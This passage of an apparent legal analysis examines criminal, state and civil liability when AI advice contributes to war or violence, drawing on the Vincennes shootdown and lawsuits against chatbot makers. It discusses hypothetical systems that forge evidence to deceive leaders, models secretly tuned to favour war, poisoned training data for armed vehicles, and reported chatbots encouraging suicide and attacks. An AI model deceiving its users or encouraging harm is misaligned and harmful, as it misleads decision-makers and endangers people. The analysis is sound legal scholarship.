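The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2007 that the modern wording, "control or direct", was stricter than the Nuremberg standard, because the post-war tribunals had considered a requirement of control and rejected it in favour of "shape or influence". He thought the modern wording would exclude industrialists and officials who helped another state commit aggression.

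This difference could decide a case about AI. Suppose the head of a technology company secretly adjusts the model that briefs a president so that it favours war, because war would be good for business. A court could convict that person under the older test, since they shape the president's policy and know what it is. Under the newer test, they could reply that the president was always free to ignore the model and so remained in control.

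### A human adviser in the system's place

In a version of the argued advice case with a human national security adviser in place of the system, the adviser knows that the attack would be manifestly illegal, argues for it with true facts and persuades the president. The most natural charge is inducing the crime. Coco explains that the persuasion must have contributed substantially to the crime, and that it does not count as inducement if the leader was already fully resolved to attack. The adviser must also have known that the persuasion would influence the leader. An adviser who won over a hesitant president would meet these conditions.

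It is less clear whether an adviser can "control or direct" a state. Nerlich argues that control can be effective without being complete, as long as the person has the power to shape political and military decisions. Otherwise, in a country with checks and balances, nobody would have enough control to be guilty. This is a good reason to include a defence minister whose plans need the president's approval, but a weaker reason to include someone who only gives opinions, because the president can commit the crime whether or not the adviser counts as a leader.

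On Nerlich's reading, a powerful national security adviser who runs meetings, chooses which options the president sees and passes on orders could therefore be convicted of aggression, but a consultant who wrote one persuasive memo probably could not. If the consultant had forged evidence of an imminent attack, the ICC could convict neither the president nor the consultant of starting the war, because the president would have a defence and the consultant would be too junior to commit aggression. A national court might still convict the consultant of another crime, such as murder.

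In the case of the deceiving system, nobody is guilty only partly because the deceiver is a machine. Even if the deceiver were human, often nobody could be convicted of aggression. But a human forger, unlike software, could still be punished under other laws and, if they were the defence minister, could be convicted of aggression committed through the innocent president.

### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

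*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes two ways to keep people from escaping punishment when AI helps choose unlawful targets. Neither would punish the machine. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability because international criminal law has traditionally required moral fault for serious crimes.

The first proposal, by Scharf and Bazzy, is to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this to AI, so commanders would have to test and monitor a system and seek out information about its faults. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the parts they influence. The humans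 responsible for a system's errors would be disciplined for them.

The other proposal treats the system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and humans who knowingly contribute to its unlawful results as accessories. Scharf and Bazzy rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to an attack on a village. The court found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the attack, including by supplying weapons. They compare AI that helps to select targets to Katanga because neither fires the weapons.

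Coco's analysis raises a serious difficulty for treating a chatbot as a subordinate or a co-perpetrator. Command responsibility requires subordinates who commit crimes, and a machine that cannot have a guilty mind commits none. The provision used against Katanga likewise refers to a group of persons, and the militia he helped consisted of people who intended to kill. A commander can still be responsible under existing categories when human subordinates misuse AI.

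Scharf and Bazzy praise the Katanga judgment for requiring knowledge, but their second proposal would extend accessory liability to people who merely "should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. That would reduce the incentive to remain ignorant of a system's faults, but it goes beyond what the judges decided.

The proposals are even weaker when applied to starting a war. Scharf and Bazzy want to hold programmers, buyers and operators responsible, but the leadership clause excludes nearly all of them from liability for aggression. A president who follows a system's honest argument for an illegal attack is already guilty, so calling the system a subordinate or a co-perpetrator adds nothing. The proposals would matter most for a president who trusted a false warning that a more careful leader would have questioned. Convicting that president would require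 adding a "should have known" standard to a crime whose drafters chose to require actual knowledge.

A duty to investigate would still be useful outside the definition of the crime, because a record of what a leader asked about a warning would help a court decide whether the leader was deceived or had avoided learning the truth. Changing that definition would require a new agreement among states. They plan a special session in 2029, but the amendment that Gavira Díaz and Petrossian describe concerns which states' leaders the court can try. It would not change the leadership and knowledge requirements.

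## State responsibility for a strike based on false advice

A leader who orders a strike because they honestly believe a false missile warning may be innocent of aggression, but their country may still have broken international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out two conditions for state responsibility in *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning the law counts it as the state's own, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. A responsible state must stop the unlawful conduct and repair the harm, often by paying compensation. In nearly every case of AI advice, attribution is easy to establish, but breach is much harder because lawyers disagree about whether a state that attacks by honest mistake has acted unlawfully.

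### How an official's act becomes the state's

States can act only through people, so the law treats the official acts of soldiers, ministers and other state organs as acts of the state. If a commander orders a strike, it is an act of the state regardless of who or what persuaded the commander, and nobody has to decide whether a chatbot could itself be a state organ. The government may be able to sue the company that built the chatbot, but it cannot tell the victims to pursue the company instead.

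As the International Law Commission explains, a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they act contrary to orders. The state would therefore still be responsible for the strike if the analyst in the mistaken report case had used a chatbot that the command had banned. A government also cannot defend itself by showing that its own law permitted the strike.

A state can also be at fault before a strike takes place. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states are responsible if they fail to ensure that the systems they develop or buy comply with international law. She adds that a responsible state may have to guarantee not to repeat the wrong, which could mean withdrawing a faulty system.

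### Whether an honest mistake can make a strike lawful

If the warning about missiles in the foreign port had been true, many lawyers would have called bombing the port self-defence. They disagree about whether believing a false warning is enough.

On one view, liability is strict, so a state breaks the law whenever it defends itself against an attack that isn't happening, however careful it was. The wording of Article 51 of the UN Charter supports this view, because it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a state reasonably thinks one is occurring.

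The Commission's list of circumstances that can excuse a state also omits mistakes. It contains consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful responses to another state's wrong), force majeure, distress and necessity. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Estonia, concludes that a mistake is not itself an excuse and does not help a state to claim any of the listed excuses. It cites the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective".

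These arguments are weaker than they look. Lawyers who accept that a state may strike before the first missile lands have already given up the most literal reading of "occurs". The absence of mistake from the Commission's list of excuses matters only if mistake has to be a separate excuse. If self-defence means responding to what a state reasonably believes is an attack, it covers reasonable mistakes. The Commission also declined to adopt a general rule about fault and left each obligation to set its own standard. However, it added that only the act matters where an obligation requires no particular state of mind, and the Charter's ban on force does not mention one.

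The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively favours a limited exception for a mistake that is "honest and objectively reasonable". The state must have really believed that it was under attack, and a careful state with the same information could have believed it too. A negligent or reckless state would fail this test. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, also judges a state's decision by what the state could have known at the time.

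Milanovic's exception covers only on-the-spot reactions. He takes this limit from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment of deliberation". The exception might cover a captain with an aircraft closing on the ship, but it would not cover a cabinet that spent two days reading an AI-written briefing. Most advice about whether to start a war goes to people who, like that cabinet, have time to deliberate.

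The reasonable mistake standard also creates a problem for the state whose port was bombed, which had done nothing wrong. If the bombing was lawful, it is unclear whether that state may strike back. If it may, two states can lawfully bomb each other. Strict liability avoids this, but it condemns a government that did everything it could. That seems less harsh for a state than for a person, since nobody goes to prison and the main consequence may be having to pay compensation. The two standards may differ even less in practice, because the Commission left open whether a state with a valid excuse must still pay for the damage.

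Older cases are of limited help. In 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) argues that the commission of inquiry applied strict liability, because it called the firing unjustifiable without finding military negligence by the Russian commander. But "unjustifiable" could also mean that a careful officer would have held fire, and the inquiry took place forty years before the UN Charter.

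### Iran Air Flight 655

A better-documented mistake occurred on 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the aircraft, bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military planes, and flew towards the ship.

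The US government gave its account in a pleading that the ICJ published in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000). According to the pleading, which is one side's defence, the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft as a symbol on a large screen, with a line for its course and speed, and gave its exact altitude on a separate readout. Aegis could not determine an aircraft's size or type, so the crew had to work that out. The ship initially classed the aircraft as "unknown--assumed enemy".

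The crew came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to intelligence reports, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and Iran might attack around the 4 July holiday. The aircraft was flying straight towards the ship, and the crew thought they had detected a signal typical of military planes. They did not detect the weather radar they would have expected from an airliner. The American ships sent four warnings on the civilian distress frequency and seven on the military one, but received no reply. The flight had left 27 minutes late, so a timetable was of little use in identifying it.

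The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. One of the ship's two guns had failed, and the ship turned sharply to use the other. The turn tilted the ship 30 degrees, and books fell off the desks in the room where the crew were tracking the aircraft. The captain told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed but told him to warn it again, and the captain waited until it was within 10.

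In its pleading, the United States acknowledges that the ship was receiving some information that did not fit an attack, but says there was very little time to assess it. AeroXplorer's *Remembering Iran Air Flight 655* recounts that a later investigation found the airliner had been climbing continuously since take-off, whereas members of the ship's crew had reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues' claim that the combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft goes further than the American account, in which the system supplied data and people made the identification. Unlike in the mistaken report case, where people believe a machine's error, the people on the *Vincennes* misread the situation even though the machine's altitude data were right. The legal question is the same, because in both cases the state acted on a false belief.

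The United States argued that it had acted in self-defence, and suggested that a state might not be responsible if it was mistaken about whether an attack was under way. According to Milanovic's research, the United Kingdom, Italy, France, Argentina, Japan, Germany and Brazil seemed to agree. Iran maintained that the shootdown was intentional. It also stressed in its main pleading that the airliner was in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters.

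*A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, a study of the case, reports that inquiries by the US Navy and the International Civil Aviation Organization attributed the shootdown to a reasonable mistake. But the conclusion the United States quoted from the civil aviation report includes only the finding that the crew perceived a military aircraft with hostile intentions, not that this perception was reasonable.

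The International Court of Justice never decided the matter. Iran sued in May 1989, and the United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. A joint letter of August 1994, mentioned in the court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, led towards a settlement, and the court removed the case from its list in February 1996. The United States had offered compensation to the victims' families soon after the shootdown, but Iran refused to let its citizens accept it. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

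The American payment for the *Vincennes* shootdown, made without admitting liability, is some evidence that states accept reasonable mistakes, but not much. It fits both a standard that excuses such mistakes and one that doesn't, since it could be an act of sympathy or a legal debt. The *Vincennes* was also already in a fight. The United States contended that the laws of armed conflict governed the shootdown, while Iran denied that the two countries were in an armed conflict. On the American view, the case is partly about how a state fights, where lawyers more readily accept reasonable mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about a state that starts the shooting.

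Iran later made a similar error. In January 2020, its forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people, and a few days later Iran admitted that they had done so by accident, according to Babel's *UIA Flight PS752 Crash*. Admitting an accident does not mean accepting legal responsibility, and the countries that lost citizens have pursued Iran through international proceedings.

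### Flawed, poisoned and competing systems

The law professor Ashley Deeks applies the reasonable mistake standard to AI in her contribution to Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy advice. She concludes that errors by AI systems will probably be unlawful unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. She bases this on three scenarios in which armed underwater vehicles fire without a human decision.

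In the first example, a state's vehicles have passed the military's standard tests but malfunction at sea, misidentify two foreign warships passing peacefully through the state's waters as attackers, and sink them. Under strict liability, the state has broken the law. Under the other standard, it may have an excuse if it took reasonable precautions, but Deeks would make the state prove that it did. That seems right, because only the state has the test records.

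In the second, another state corrupts the data used to train the vehicles, and the vehicles fire missiles at a third country's naval centre and at a cruise ship that can carry 1,000 passengers. If the tampering came before the owner tested the vehicles, and reasonable security or testing would have exposed it, the owner is probably responsible. If the tampering came after testing and got past reasonable defences, the owner has a better excuse.

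In the last scenario, one state's vehicles approach another's and probe them with sonar. The second state's vehicles are trained to jam sonar, and the first state's are trained to answer jamming with warning shots. The second state's vehicles respond to the shots with missiles. Each system does what its makers intended. Deeks thinks the better view is that both states acted unreasonably, because such encounters are now easy to predict, though they may have been too rare to foresee in 2015.

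Deeks thinks a reasonable state would use enough good data, test the system in realistic conditions, make sure that it used force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat, and review the weapon's legality. More controversially, she thinks the state would demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against a hostile system before deployment. If states think reasonableness doesn't require this much, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard of "abundance of caution" for decisions to use force. The decision to deploy the malfunctioning vehicles would probably not meet that standard, since such tests should have revealed the fault.

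Deeks says that the result in the malfunction scenario would presumably be the same if the state had used a decision-support system. This is plausible with regard to testing, since a ministry that gives its analysts an untested chatbot is no more careful than one that puts untested software in an underwater vehicle. But a human decision gives the state another chance to be careful or careless. A commander can ask where a report came from or send someone to look at the manifest, while an underwater vehicle can run only the checks its makers built in. A state whose officers had time to check and did not would find it hard to argue that its mistake was reasonable, even if the system had an excellent record.

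A human decision also raises the question of whose belief has to be reasonable. In the mistaken report case, the commander has no reason to doubt what looks like an ordinary intelligence report, but the analyst knows that a chatbot wrote it. If only the commander's belief counts, a state could make its mistakes count as more reasonable by telling its commanders less. The Commission treats the state as a unit when assigning responsibility, and although that rule is about whose acts count, the same approach makes sense here. The question would then be whether the state as a whole had good reason to fire, given what its analyst knew and what the state had failed to require.

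The same reasoning applies when the system deceives its users. The state chose to rely on its own software, even if the message that software forged might have fooled any commander. If the state never tested whether the system would invent evidence, it could hardly call the resulting belief reasonable. Thorough testing would give it a better argument, but only under the reasonable mistake standard.

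Neither standard helps the state in the argued advice case, because the leader has made no mistake about the facts. A state cannot excuse an illegal attack by showing that the argument for it was persuasive.

### When another state plants the advice

CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* resembles the planted advice case. One state secretly attacks a second state's power grid and leaves false traces leading to a third. The second state believes the evidence and cuts power in the third. CCDCOE concludes that the deceived state is responsible for the retaliation despite its mistake. The deceiver is responsible to the state it hacked, but not to the third state for the retaliation it provoked.

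This result is surprising because criminal law often treats someone who deceives another person into doing harm as the real offender. But each state is normally responsible only for its own conduct. The Commission recognised three main exceptions, none of which fits deception well. A state can be responsible in connection with another state's wrongful act if it knowingly helps with the act, directs and controls it, or coerces the other state into it.

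Help means assisting a state that is carrying out a wrongful act, for example by lending it an airfield. The Commission limited direction and control to actual domination of the operation, and expressly excluded mere incitement or suggestion. Coercion must leave the other state with no effective choice, and a leader who orders a strike after reading a tampered system's advice could still have chosen not to.

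The United States and Britain once disagreed over whether Britain had used pressure or persuasion on another state. During the First World War, Romania destroyed oil facilities belonging to an American-owned company as Germany prepared to invade, and the United States claimed that Britain had compelled Romania to do so. Britain replied that its influence had not gone beyond "persuasion and good counsel". According to the Commission, the governments disagreed about whether there had been compulsion, but not about whether compulsion would have made Britain responsible.

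According to the Commission's commentary, a state that incites another to break the law is generally not responsible for the result unless it also gives concrete support or directs and controls the act. Particular treaties can change this, as the Genocide Convention does by banning incitement to genocide. The general rule makes sense when one government openly urges another to attack, since the second can refuse, but much less sense when the urging is hidden inside an AI system the second government trusts, because that government doesn't know it is being influenced.

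The deceived state might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply with the law. The plea fails if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Deeks thinks lawyers could disagree about whether the plea covers hacked underwater vehicles. Some would say that the owner had lost control of its weapons, others that anyone who deploys such weapons should expect hacking. The plea is much weaker when a human decided to strike, because holding fire is still possible even if false advice may make it hard to see a reason to do so.

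The state that planted the advice may still have broken the law itself. Tampering with a government's system can violate that government's sovereignty or the ban on intervening in its affairs. Deeks goes further than CCDCOE on the tampering state's responsibility to the country that was hit. In her example, a state tampers with vehicles that can launch missiles, and she sees a stronger argument that it caused an illegal use of force against that country if it could foresee that they might do so. No human stands between the tampering and the missiles, so the hacker came close to firing someone else's weapons. In CCDCOE's example, a government examined the evidence and decided to retaliate. The planted advice case is closer to CCDCOE's, although a hacker who knew that the leader always followed the system could foresee the strike almost as well as the hacker in Deeks's example.

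The choice of standard matters most here because it can determine whether any state is responsible for the attack. Under strict liability, the attacked country can always hold the deceived state responsible. Under the reasonable mistake standard, the deceived state might be excused, and if CCDCOE is right that the deceiver is not responsible either, no state would be responsible. This responsibility gap would arise even if everyone knew who had planted the advice. Holding the deceiver responsible for attacks it could foresee would close the gap without condemning a government that had been careful.

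### If the boarding had gone ahead

If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in 2026, the boarding would have been easy to attribute to the United States. The troops, the commander and the analyst all worked for the United States, so their actions would have counted as acts of the state whether or not the analyst was allowed to use the chatbot.

The United States probably could not have relied on self-defence, because a cargo of nuclear components would not have been an armed attack even if the report had been true. Its best argument would have been the wartime right to search neutral ships, if it reasonably suspected that this one was supplying Iran. Outside war, the law of the sea lets a warship board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only for a few reasons, such as suspected piracy, and requires compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded.

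Even under a test of reasonable suspicion, the American position would have been weak. A boarding without the last-minute recheck would have skipped a precaution that was available and worked. The people preparing the boarding also had time to ask questions, while the captain of the *Vincennes* had only a few minutes. Washington's own analyst knew about the chatbot, which would have weakened any argument that an officer reading a standard intelligence report had no reason to suspect one was involved.

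If Chinese forces had fired on the boarding party, Beijing would also have had to show that it was defending itself and that force was necessary. In her scenario of the poisoned vehicles, Deeks argues that a state whose system has caused a mistaken strike should contact the victim state at once and perhaps share technical evidence of what went wrong. If the victim believes the explanation, it should conclude that it doesn't need to respond with force. To follow that advice, Washington would have had to tell Beijing within hours that a chatbot had misread a cargo list, and disclose intelligence files to prove it. Deeks also warns that adversaries may forgive a machine's error less readily than a human's.

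## What courts have said when a chatbot encouraged the harm

If American forces had injured the Chinese ship's crew, the victims might have sued the company that built the chatbot. No court has judged a war started on the advice of an AI, so a judge would have to reason from cases about individuals who harmed themselves or others after long exchanges with a chatbot. An English court has sentenced one such person. In the United States, families have brought dozens of suits against AI companies, but the main suits have so far led to settlements and preliminary rulings, with no decision on whether a chatbot caused a death.

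### The crossbow at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill.

Earlier that month, Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. When he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise", according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. He asked whether he would be able to do it, and it said yes. Three days before his arrest, he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him.

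In *R v Chail* (2023), Mr Justice Hilliard had to decide how far Chail was to blame. One psychiatrist thought Chail's loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. The judge accepted that by the day of the offences Chail had become psychotic and believed he was talking to an angel through the app.

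But Chail had come up with the plan early in 2021, before he was psychotic, and had bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail's responsibility was "still significant" and sentenced him, the only defendant, to nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital. He reduced the sentences because of Chail's mental disorder, but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

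Chail resembles the president who already wants to attack and uses a system that strengthens that wish. But the judgment is weak evidence about causation, because Chail had pleaded guilty and the judge did not need to decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

The chatbot may also have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, after he said he would probably die, it told him his purpose was to live. The judge accepted that Chail remembered this in the castle grounds and abandoned his plan. An investigator who searched a leader's conversations only for encouragement to attack could miss a similar restraining effect.

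### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he had fallen in love with one that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages, he asked what would happen if he "came home" to it right away, and it urged him to. Garcia sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, which had allegedly contributed technology.

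In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Megan Garcia pursue most of her claims over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling concerns whether they would be enough to win if Garcia proved them. The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent the suicide because they had no special relationship with Setzer. Garcia conceded that they had never had physical custody of him, but the judge found that they had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had allegedly created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were in a position to control.

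A duty to take care does not establish that carelessness caused the death. The judge did not decide whether Setzer's own act broke the chain of causation. Probably no court will now, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them. In the complaint, quoted in the Daily Journal, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

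OpenAI replied that the death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company also argued that his misuse of the platform caused his actions.

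One argument is that Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts and might have died without ChatGPT, in which case ChatGPT would not be a but-for cause. But a person can live with such thoughts for years and die only after some new influence. The misuse argument is that Raine's own conduct was the legally important cause, so it could succeed even if ChatGPT made a difference. This argument is weaker if OpenAI could have predicted that kind of misuse.

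A California court has grouped the Raines' suit with eleven others, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) explains. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) described the families as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

### Suits over violence against other people

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that by September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over psychological harm, injury or death. The cases most similar to a military strike are those in which a user attacked someone else, because the victims took no part in the conversation and had no chance to ignore the chatbot.

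In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that she was trying to kill him. Her estate sued separately, and OpenAI argued that his estate's suit should be dismissed because the two overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss it in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. A court could therefore find that the same conversations caused one death but not the other.

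If the estate's account is right, Soelberg attacked because he falsely believed he was in danger, like a leader who bombs a port because of a false missile warning. The comparison is imperfect because Soelberg was allegedly delusional, whereas a sane and careful leader could believe the warning.

The suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 raise the question of whether a chatbot's maker can be liable when the chatbot gives accurate information. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the two people killed, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, and told him when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Ikner pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. It later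 argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In late November 2026, it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

In the largest group of suits, OpenAI knew more about the user. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without alerting the police, and she opened another. The plaintiffs say that the company's investigators recommended telling the police and that its leaders overruled them. OpenAI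 disputes their description of how it made the decision.

The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's design reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts, which made the attack an "entirely foreseeable result", in the words of a complaint quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). They also claim that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. This second claim could succeed even if the conversations had no effect on the attacker, but the plaintiffs would have to show what the police would have done.

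OpenAI answered in November that it had no duty to warn the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un a juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), it also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It added that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack. This drop makes it less likely that a late conversation prompted the shooting, but earlier ones could still have influenced it. A hearing on 17 December will consider whether the cases belong in Canada.

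### How civil law treats the user's own act

To win a negligence claim, a victim must usually show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the carelessness, which often depends on whether it was foreseeable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that someone else's later act, even a crime, does not end the defendant's liability if the risk of that act is what made the defendant careless. A company that carelessly encouraged violent users could therefore not escape liability merely because a user chose to be violent.

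English civil law can reach a similar result, despite the criminal courts' rule about free and informed choices. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind killed himself in a police cell after officers failed to take proper precautions. The House of Lords held that his deliberate act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against that very act. It halved the damages to reflect his own responsibility, so a civil court can divide responsibility between a careless defendant and a person who acted freely.

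In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers who explain how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The taskforce considers that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot itself be liable. Claimants have to sue the people or companies behind the system, and ordinary principles of negligence apply. A court would therefore ask what the developer, supplier and user could each have foreseen and prevented.

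In the mistaken report case, if the company had carelessly exaggerated the chatbot's accuracy, the commander's order would probably not break the chain of causation, because it would be a foreseeable result of the exaggeration. The argued advice case would be harder for a victim to win. The leader's order might be just as foreseeable, but if the system gave accurate facts and a reasonable argument, it is unclear what the company did carelessly.

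Product liability depends on whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm. The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that ChatGPT is a "dynamic" online service, not a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have typically viewed software as a service and that the negligence claims will probably depend on causation.

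A persuasive argument for war seems to be an idea rather than a product, so a product liability claim over it would be difficult. A false cargo identification is harder to classify. American courts have treated inaccurate flight charts as defective products, but in 1991 an appeals court refused to do the same for a book that misidentified edible mushrooms. A chatbot that a ministry buys to identify cargoes is more like a flight chart, because its users rely on it for technical facts, while a general chatbot that an analyst happens to ask about a cargo is closer to the book.

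Companies also argue that they are protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the United States. The judge in Setzer's case was not prepared to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts decide that it is, claims over advice that persuades by argument would be at greatest risk, because American law protects most political advocacy.

### What would block a claim over a war

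Such a claim would be hard to win, as the lawsuit over the *Vincennes* shootdown shows. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* in 1992. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but excludes claims arising from the armed forces' combatant activities "during time of war", and the judges held that this exclusion applies even without a formal declaration of war. They also reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat, even by mistake, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would undermine this rule.

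The exclusion is less certain to cover the attack that starts a war. In *Koohi*, American and Iranian forces had already fought repeatedly. If a false report caused an attack on a country at peace with the United States, victims could argue that there was no "time of war" when the commander fired. The government could reply that the attack itself was combat, or rely on a separate exclusion for officials' policy decisions. American courts have also disagreed about how far the combat exclusion protects contractors, especially those that ignored military instructions.

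Another obstacle is the government contractor defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988 after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a design defect if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

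This defence fits a chatbot less well than a helicopter. If the military buys a copy of a commercial chatbot, it may never have specified how the model should behave, and a false answer may not meet the specifications that do exist. A developer that hid test results showing that the chatbot invented facts would also fail the third condition. But if an agency knew the error rate and ordered the developer to remove a safeguard, the developer would have a strong defence.

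Judges may also refuse to review a decision to attack. In 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the U.S. government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said the intelligence was false. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed their suit because it would have required judges to decide whether the attack was justified, which the court considered a political question for the elected branches. Victims in the mistaken report case would have a very similar complaint.

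Suing the software company might avoid the problem, since a judge could ask whether a chatbot misread a cargo list without asking whether the strike was wise. The judges in *Koohi* did not think the political question doctrine barred the families' claims. But a company could bring the military decision back into the case by arguing that the commander should have checked the report. In 2011, another appeals court dismissed a suit against a military contractor partly because its defence would have required judges to question military decisions. The government could also withhold secret evidence, so victims of a strike might never see the analyst's questions, whereas the Raines can rely on their son's chat history.

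English law recognises combat immunity but may leave more room for claims about choices made long before a battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed claims over a friendly-fire incident in Iraq to proceed, including one alleging that the ministry had failed to equip tanks with technology for identifying friendly vehicles. By the same reasoning, a claim about buying an untested chatbot might survive where a claim about the commander's decision to fire would not. But the claimants in *Smith* were British soldiers and their families, and foreign victims would find it harder to show that the ministry owed them a duty.

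A company whose contract prohibits using its model for targeting could argue, as OpenAI did about Raine, that misuse caused the harm. That argument would be weak if the company knew its customer was ignoring the prohibition and kept supplying the model, and unavailable if the contract allowed the use. Contract terms bind the company and its customer, so they do not by themselves remove a victim's right to sue, but they can determine who finally pays. A 1958 US law lets agencies promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work, so the government might end up paying for a successful claim against a software company.

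## How historians and inquiries decide who started a war

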